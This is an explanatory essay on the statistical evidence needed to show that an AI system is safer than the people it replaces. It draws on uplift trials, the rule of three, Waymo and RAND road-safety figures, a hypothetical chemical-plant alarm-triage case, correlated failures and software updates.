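Real work is also messier than benchmark tasks. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 features of this messiness, such as new situations, limited resources and the need to coordinate in real time. Each extra feature lowered the tested models' success by roughly 8%, after controlling for task length. None of the tasks had more than eight of these features, and very few penalized a single mistake. Newer models probably cope better, but a security team faces many of these features at once during an attack.

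Consistency matters most when an AI system approves actions, because the person or program asking for approval can try again. Suppose the system wrongly approves a harmful request 2% of the time. If an attacker sends 20 slightly different versions and the mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 33% (1 − 0.98²⁰). A human reviewer might become suspicious after the third request, or might get tired and give in. A test with one try per request would not capture either reaction, and would make the AI look safer than it is against a persistent attacker.

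### Randomized trials

A randomized trial can compare people and AI under working conditions. In AI evaluation, most such trials are human uplift studies, which measure how much access to an AI system changes people's performance. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets out five principles and 33 guidelines for them, drawn from medicine, economics, psychology and software engineering. Each guideline comes with a reason, instructions and supporting evidence, to help researchers plan trials and readers judge them. The field still lacks common standards and a shared vocabulary, so results from different trials are hard to combine.

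The guidelines build on earlier advice, including RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025), which organizes suggestions for uplift studies and benchmarks by stage, from design to documentation. The aims of these suggestions include internal validity (whether a study supports its conclusion about the people and tasks it tested) and external validity (whether that conclusion holds elsewhere). A laboratory comparison of code reviewers could have excellent internal validity and still poorly predict how a company's own staff would perform.

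In METR's pilot *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active work to make a program for training AI models run faster. METR randomly assigned them to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because both groups used AI, this comparison does not show how much faster either model made people than working without AI.

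Everyone in the pilot had an AI model, so it can't show how people would have done without one or how either model would have done without a person. It also used a single task, which reveals little about other work. The pilot tested which model helps people more. A company that wants to replace its reviewers needs to compare people working without a model to a model working without people.

Such a company could randomly assign incoming code changes to its current reviewers, to reviewers with AI, or to AI alone, and plant the same kinds of flaws in all three groups. Someone would have to check the AI-only decisions before they took effect. The company should decide in advance what counts as a serious flaw and how to score cases that a reviewer or the AI refers to someone else. It should also have some reviewers work without AI throughout the trial, because people who use it for half their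 cases may change how they handle the rest. Serious flaws are rare and reviewers may catch most of them, so even a well-designed trial could need very many code changes to show which group misses fewer.

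## How much evidence a claim of greater safety needs

An AI system with no recorded failures may be extremely safe, or it may have had few chances to fail. The number of chances it has had without failing limits how high its true failure rate could plausibly be.

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that still fits reasonably well with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

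(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to fellow surgeons for series of more than 30 patients, because some surgeons were reporting no deaths or complications after keyhole operations. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a complication could still have a true complication rate of 3%.

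Showing that an AI system fails less than once in 1,000 trials takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. The number of trials needed to show that the system is safer than people depends on the human failure rate, which may be uncertain. Analysts at Halden often disagreed about human error by a factor of 100. If the human rate were 0.01, the system would need 300 trials without a failure; if it were 0.0001, the system would need 30,000. A company that stopped at 300 could be replacing people with a system that fails 100 times as often as they do. Measuring human performance better may be cheaper than running another 29,700 tests.

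Requiring a test with no failures can also reject a system that is safer than people. If people fail once in 1,000 trials and the AI fails half as often, the AI has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. To have an 80% chance, it would have to fail about one-thirteenth as often as people. Evaluators can instead decide in advance to run a longer test and allow a few failures. The test needs about 4,700 trials if one failure is allowed and about 6,300 if two are allowed.

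### Road deaths

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organization RAND, Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to automated cars. Americans died in crashes at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher, automated cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. For reported injuries, which are about 70 times as common, 3.9 million miles without one would be enough.

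Real cars will sometimes be in fatal crashes, so Kalra and Paddock also considered a fleet with a death rate 20% lower than that of human drivers. The fleet would have to drive about 5 billion miles for a 50% chance of demonstrating the difference, and 11 billion for an 80% chance. If the improvement were only 5%, it would have to drive 215 billion.

A much safer fleet needs far fewer miles to show that it is safer than human drivers, but the formula behind these figures becomes unreliable in that case. For a fleet with 80% fewer deaths than human drivers, it gives 177 million miles, which is too few because even a fleet with no deaths would need 275 million. The error arises because the formula uses the bell curve, a poor approximation when the expected number of deaths is below one. An exact calculation gives about 580 million miles. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticizes RAND's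 model and similar ones for using this approximation, and proposes a method for fleets with zero to ten fatal crashes.

Waymo had driven 271.3 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026 and was adding more than 4 million a week. Apollo Go, a Chinese robotaxi service, announced in February that it had passed 118 million driverless miles, but the Chinese government publishes no crash data, according to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026).

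Waymo's miles were not free of fatal crashes, although in the known cases another vehicle started the collision or ran into the Waymo.

- In January 2025, a speeding vehicle in San Francisco hit a line of stopped cars that included an empty Waymo, and a passenger in another car died. NBC Bay Area's Bigad Shaban reported that this was the first fatal collision in the United States to involve a car with nobody in the driver's seat.
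- In September 2025, according to Understanding AI, a motorcycle hit a Waymo from behind as the car turned into a parking lot. The impact threw the rider in front of another car, and the rider died in the hospital.
- In August 2026, a vehicle in Dallas struck a pedestrian and threw the person into a Waymo's path, according to Alvarez (2026), in *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)*.

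*Has Waymo caused a fatal crash*, a page by the law firm Reyes Law, also counts three fatal crashes through August 2026, two of them before the end of June. At the 2013 national rate, about three deaths would be expected over 271.3 million miles, with a 43% chance of two or fewer. This is only a rough check, because the national rate includes motorcycles, highways and rural roads, and spreads each death over the miles of every vehicle in the crash. Excluding crashes that Waymo did not cause would be fair only if researchers did the same for human drivers.

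Waymo says it has not driven enough miles for a statistical comparison of deaths. A fleet that has had two fatal crashes needs about 580 million miles to show that its rate is below 1.09 per 100 million miles. At 4 million miles a week, Waymo would need about another year and a half to reach that total, provided it had no more fatal crashes.

The evidence on serious injuries is much stronger, but a count of zero is better evidence in some cities than in others. In one announcement, Waymo highlighted 5.4 million miles in Atlanta without a crash that caused serious injury or death. A typical driver would have had about 1.2 such crashes over that distance, so even if Waymo's cars were only as safe as a typical driver, there would be a 30% chance of none. Waymo also reports none in Los Angeles, where it has driven 67 million miles and people would have had about ten. The rule of three gives an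 upper limit of 0.045 per million miles for Waymo's rate there, 70% below the human rate of 0.15.

Waymo takes injury severity from police reports and marks a case as "unknown" if it cannot get the report in time. If two such cases in Los Angeles turned out to be serious, the upper limit would rise to about 0.09, still well below the human rate.

### How much worse is acceptable

A regulator may accept evidence that an AI system is not much less safe than people, rather than proof that it is safer, if the system is cheaper or reaches people who now get no service. Researchers check this with a non-inferiority test, in which the margin is the largest increase in risk they will accept. The system passes if the upper end of the confidence interval for the increase is below the margin. In the Swedish breast-screening trial, for example, the margin was a 20% increase in interval cancers.

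Kalra and Paddock mention that testing whether a fleet is not much worse than human drivers, rather than whether it is safer, could reduce the miles needed. If a fleet is really 20% safer than human drivers, by their formula it takes 11 billion miles to show that it is safer, but only about 5 billion to show that it is no more than 10% worse.

The margin is a decision about how much extra harm to risk, so it should not be left to statisticians or to the company selling the system. In 2013, 32,719 people died on American roads. If automated cars replaced all human drivers and had a 10% higher death rate, about 3,300 more people would die each year.

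Margins can also compound. If each version may be up to 10% worse than what it replaces, the fifth could be 61% worse than the people the first one replaced (1.1⁵ = 1.61). Each comparison should therefore use the original human baseline, or a better one if people have improved.

### When both rates are uncertain

Kalra and Paddock treated the human death rate as an exact number to get the lowest possible figure for the required test mileage. They point out that one year's deaths give only an estimate of the underlying rate, that many injuries and crashes go unreported, and that human driving keeps getting safer. The death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, so a car 20% safer than drivers in 1994 would have been 27% more dangerous than drivers in 2013.

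A large human sample leaves little statistical uncertainty in the human error rate. Waymo showed this using its own record of 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles. It held the human crash rate fixed and varied the number of human miles used to estimate it. Beyond 100 million human miles, the confidence interval for the difference between the two crash rates barely changed, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty came from the small number of Waymo crashes. At a plant or hospital, the human sample is often the smaller one, and further tests of the AI can't reduce the uncertainty in the human error rate.

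Evaluators can distort the comparison if they assume the worst about the AI to be cautious. Suppose an AI system has three parts and fails if any part fails, and each part has passed 300 tests without a failure. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1% for each part, and adding these gives 3%. But if the total failure rate were 3%, the chance of seeing no failures would be about 1 in 8,000. The correct upper limit for the whole system is still about 1%. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns about combining pessimistic estimates in this way, and also warns that decision makers who use the rule of three for one option and another method for the other may reach incoherent conclusions.

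Winkler, Smith and Fryback argue in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that it is "better to be candid than conservative". They recommend starting from what analysts already know about the failure rate, because the standard priors that assume no such knowledge can give conflicting estimates. For example, after 200 tests without a failure, a prior that treats every failure rate as equally likely gives an average estimate of 0.5%, while the Jeffreys prior used for the Halden crews gives 0.25%.

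If the same AI had failed once in 300 similar tests at another plant, the analyst could combine the two records and estimate a failure rate of 1 in 500, or 0.2%. Combining them is reasonable only if the plants are similar. A company with an interest in the result could choose favorable earlier evidence, so it should also publish the estimate without that evidence.

### Alarm triage at a plant

In a hypothetical chemical plant, sensors set off hundreds of alarms a day, most of them harmless. An operator decides which to escalate and which to dismiss, a job known as alarm triage. The managers want to give this job to an AI system. Operators missed 1 of 40 real hazards, while the AI missed 0 of 200 in tests.

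| | Hazards missed | Observed miss rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators | 1 of 40 | 2.5% | 0.06% to 13.2% |
| AI system | 0 of 200 | 0% | 0% to 1.8% |

The rule of three gives 1.5% for the AI instead of 1.8%. GraphPad's *The meaning of 95% confidence when the numerator is zero* explains that an ordinary 95% interval leaves a 2.5% chance of error at each end. A failure rate cannot be below zero, so when there are no recorded failures, only the upper end can be wrong and the interval has 97.5% confidence.

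The intervals overlap. Fisher's exact test gives a more direct answer to whether chance could explain the difference. There was one miss among 240 hazards. If operators and the AI were equally reliable, that miss was equally likely to fall on any of the 240, and 40 of them belonged to the operators:

40 ÷ 240 = 0.17

Even if the AI and the operators were equally reliable, there would be a 17% chance that the operators had the only miss. The probability that the AI is better also depends on how plausible that was before the test, so it is not simply 83%.

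The managers could keep testing the AI, but it would need more than 760 tests without a miss to bring the figure below 5%. Even then, the result would depend on a single human mistake, because there would be no difference to test if the operator had caught that hazard too. Measuring the operators on more hazards would be more useful. If they missed 5 of 200 and the AI missed 0 of 200, the chance of all five misses falling on the operators' side would be about 3%, assuming both were equally likely to miss a hazard. It would be about 6% if the test also allowed for an equally large difference in the operators' favor.

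If a supervisor checks the alarms that operators dismiss, the miss rate of the current process also depends on how often the supervisor overlooks the same hazards. The table uses THERP's levels of dependence and an assumed miss rate of 2.5% for each person working alone.

| Dependence between operator and supervisor | Hazards both miss | Clean AI tests needed to show a lower rate |
|---|---|---|
| Complete (the supervisor adds nothing) | 2.5% | 120 |
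| High | 1.3% | 234 |
| Moderate | 0.41% | 730 |
| Low | 0.18% | 1,600 |
| Zero | 0.06% | 4,800 |

If the managers knew these rates exactly, 200 tests without a miss would show that the AI was better than one operator. They would not show that it was better than the operator and supervisor together, unless the supervisor caught nothing the operator missed. If the supervisor caught the operator's one miss, the pair missed 0 of 40 hazards. In that case neither the pair nor the AI has missed a hazard, so the data give no evidence that the AI is better. If the supervisor will stay after the AI takes over, the managers should test the AI and supervisor together.

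The count of missed hazards also leaves out false alarms. An AI system could miss nothing by escalating every case, which would overwhelm the people who have to respond.

Severity can reverse the result as well. Suppose a larger study covers 1,000 hazards, 50 of them serious.

| | Minor hazards missed | Serious hazards missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators | 24 | 1 | 25 |
| AI system | 2 | 3 | 5 |

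The AI misses a fifth as many hazards as the operators. But if missing a serious hazard is *w* times as bad as missing a minor one, the operators' total harm is 24 + *w* and the AI's is 2 + 3*w*. The two are equal when *w* is 11. If a minor hazard means a small leak and a serious one means a cloud of toxic gas, *w* could easily be over 100, which would make the AI more than twice as harmful. People will disagree about the exact weight, so it is more useful to report the break-even point than a single weighted score.

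There is also much less evidence about serious hazards. If only 10 of the 200 hazards in the AI's original test were serious, catching all 10 would still be consistent with missing up to 26% of serious hazards. Combining the most serious categories provides more cases, and works as long as the combined category includes everything above a certain severity. Waymo counts deaths together with serious injuries for this reason. A system that turned serious injuries into deaths would look safer if researchers counted only the injuries.

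### Copies of one system and updates

A company that replaces the operators at 20 plants with the same AI risks the same mistake at all of them. Suppose a cold snap causes an unusual pattern of alarms at every plant. If each operator independently has a 1% chance of missing it, the expected number of misses is 0.2, and the chance that all 20 operators miss it is practically zero. If instead there is a 1% chance that the AI has a blind spot for this pattern, the expected number is still 0.2, but there is a 1% chance that the AI misses it at all 20 plants. The resulting accidents could overwhelm emergency services that could have handled one.

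People can share failures too. Seven Halden crews had an indicator that wrongly showed a valve was closed, and all seven failed to shut off the leak. But people have different experience and habits, so they vary more than copies of one program do.

Shared failures have already affected robotaxis. In early April 2026, Apollo Go's cars stopped across the Chinese city of Wuhan, some of them on freeways, after the service apparently shut down. This seems to have caused several crashes. Understanding AI reviewed 78 crashes that involved a driverless Waymo and caused an injury or set off an airbag, and found that other drivers had caused most of them. Where Waymo may have made a mistake, it was nearly always too much caution, such as stopping in the wrong place. Every car with the same software is likely to have the same tendency.

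Shared failures also weaken test results, because the rule of three assumes independent trials. If the plant's 200 test hazards are slight variations on 10 recorded incidents, an AI that handles one version of an incident will probably handle the other versions too. The test then provides evidence closer to 10 trials than to 200. Running many copies of the AI on the same alarms adds even less evidence.

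An update can introduce a new failure or fail to remove an old one. In October 2025, NHTSA began investigating Waymo after one of its cars passed a stopped school bus in Atlanta. School Transportation News' *Investigation into Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continues Following Latest Collision with Student* reported that Waymo's cars were still illegally passing school buses in Austin despite several attempts to fix the problem.

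In January 2026, a remote worker in Michigan answered "No" to a prompt from a self-driving car in Austin, which then drove past a school bus with its stop arms out, according to the NTSB, the US transportation safety board. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and none crashed. An injury rate would not reveal this kind of failure, even if it happened every week.

Retesting each software version on the road is slow. Waymo's human baseline is 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles, so a new version would need to drive about 14 million miles without such a crash to show that its rate was lower. The whole fleet could drive this far in three and a half weeks, but it would need more than a year to drive the 275 million miles needed to show the same for deaths. By then, engineers would probably have changed the software again.

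Waymo therefore combines the miles from all its software versions, which gives larger samples but can hide a bad update. Suppose a fleet has 0.67 injury crashes per million miles over 250 million miles, and an update doubles the rate for the next 20 million. The combined rate rises only to 0.72. Waymo uses separate safety tests and criteria to judge a new version before release.

The plant could keep a collection of every hazard that its operators or the AI have missed, and test the AI on it after each update. It would also need new hazards that the developer has not seen, because engineers can fix the known cases without fixing the underlying weakness. After a small change to the display, a short test may be enough. If the developer replaces the underlying model, earlier results are weak evidence about the new system, and the plant should repeat most of the testing.

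### A procedure for the plant

The managers could organize the whole comparison in six steps.

1. Before seeing any results, they write down the comparator, the definition of a failure, the margin and the severity levels. The comparator might be one operator and the supervisor, on all shifts, with the present displays. A failure might be a real hazard that nobody escalates within ten minutes. It is much harder to agree on a definition after an awkward case. In October 2025, a Waymo stopped in a freeway lane near the Golden Gate Bridge after a routing error. An SUV trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Nobody touched the Waymo, so Waymo's statistical comparison would leave this crash out, although the car's mistake contributed to it.

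2. They measure the current process. Engineers add simulated hazards to the ordinary stream of alarms and investigate a random sample of the alarms that staff dismissed, because hazards that nobody noticed will not be in the log. If the staff miss 10 of 400 hazards, the observed rate is again 2.5%, but the 95% interval narrows to roughly 1% to 5%.

3. They run the AI alongside the staff without giving it any authority. It sees the same alarms at the same time, and the staff do not see its decisions. Suppose the AI misses 2 of the 400 hazards, one of which the staff also miss. That leaves nine hazards that only the staff missed and one that only the AI missed. If both were equally reliable, a split at least this uneven would happen only about 2% of the time. The comparison works with fairly few misses because both sides face exactly the same hazards. It can't show how the AI would deal with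 the consequences of its own decisions.

4. They compare results by severity and for a few important subgroups, such as night shifts, old sensors and times when many alarms sound together. They choose these subgroups in advance, because among 20 subgroups with no real differences, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear significant at the 5% level. Small subgroups may only be able to reveal very large problems.

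5. They set rules for stopping. For example, they could halt the trial if the AI misses two of the first 100 hazards. This rule would catch an AI that misses 5% of hazards 96% of the time, and would wrongly halt one that misses 0.5% about 9% of the time. They also fix the date or number of hazards at which they will judge success. Checking five times and stopping at the first favorable result would raise the risk of a false success from 5% to about 14%.

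6. They have outsiders review the baseline as well as the AI's results. The reviewers need access to the original alarms, including those the managers excluded, and should score a sample without knowing who made each decision. IIHS did some of this for Waymo, but its president, David Harkey, warned that the present data collection system could not support continuous monitoring of a large expansion.

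If the AI passes, the managers can first give it authority over minor alarms at one plant and keep counting failures. Operators should keep practicing so they can take the job back if a later version does worse.

### The cost of waiting

All this testing takes time, and people keep making mistakes in the meantime. Kalra and Paddock call it a serious error to conclude that automated cars are no better than people when they are better, because this could delay a useful technology and needlessly prolong the risks from human drivers. If automated cars could cut the 32,719 road deaths of 2013 by 20%, each year of delay in replacing human drivers nationwide would mean about 6,500 more deaths.

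Waymo cites another RAND study to explain why it does not wait for perfect technology. The study compared introducing automated cars when they are only slightly safer than people with waiting years for much safer ones, and found that introducing them earlier would prevent more harm. This is a strong argument against demanding perfection, but it assumes that the cars are already slightly safer, which the evidence has to establish. If they were 20% more dangerous than people, the same nationwide change would cause 6,500 more deaths a year.

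Delay does much less harm when the first deployment is small. Kalra and Paddock's fleet of 100 cars would drive about 22 million miles a year. A fleet that size would save about one life every 21 years if it were 20% safer than human drivers, or cause about one extra death in that time if it were 20% more dangerous. A small fleet can therefore provide evidence about crashes and injuries at little risk, while a nationwide launch would risk thousands of lives on the same uncertain estimate. Kalra and Paddock recommend pilot studies, along with rules that regulators revise as they learn more.

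A less rigorous human baseline may be enough when the AI is not replacing anyone. If nobody watches the plant's alarms at night, an AI that catches 80% of hazards is a large improvement, unless the managers could do better by hiring someone. An AI that only adds warnings to the operators' own checks also needs less evidence, though the managers should make sure the operators don't become less careful.

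A precise human baseline also matters less when the gap between the AI's miss rate and the operators' is very wide. Suppose the best available evidence puts the operators' miss rate somewhere between 0.1% and 10%. If the AI handled 6,000 varied, realistic hazards without a miss, the upper limit on its miss rate would be 0.05%, half the lowest plausible human rate. A better human baseline would show how much safer the AI was, but it would probably not change the decision.

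A strong baseline is most important when a mistake could kill many people, the same software will run at many sites, and the company plans to dismiss the staff who could take over again. In those circumstances, 0 misses out of 200 for the software and 1 out of 40 for the operators is a good reason to run a larger trial, but not to replace the operators.
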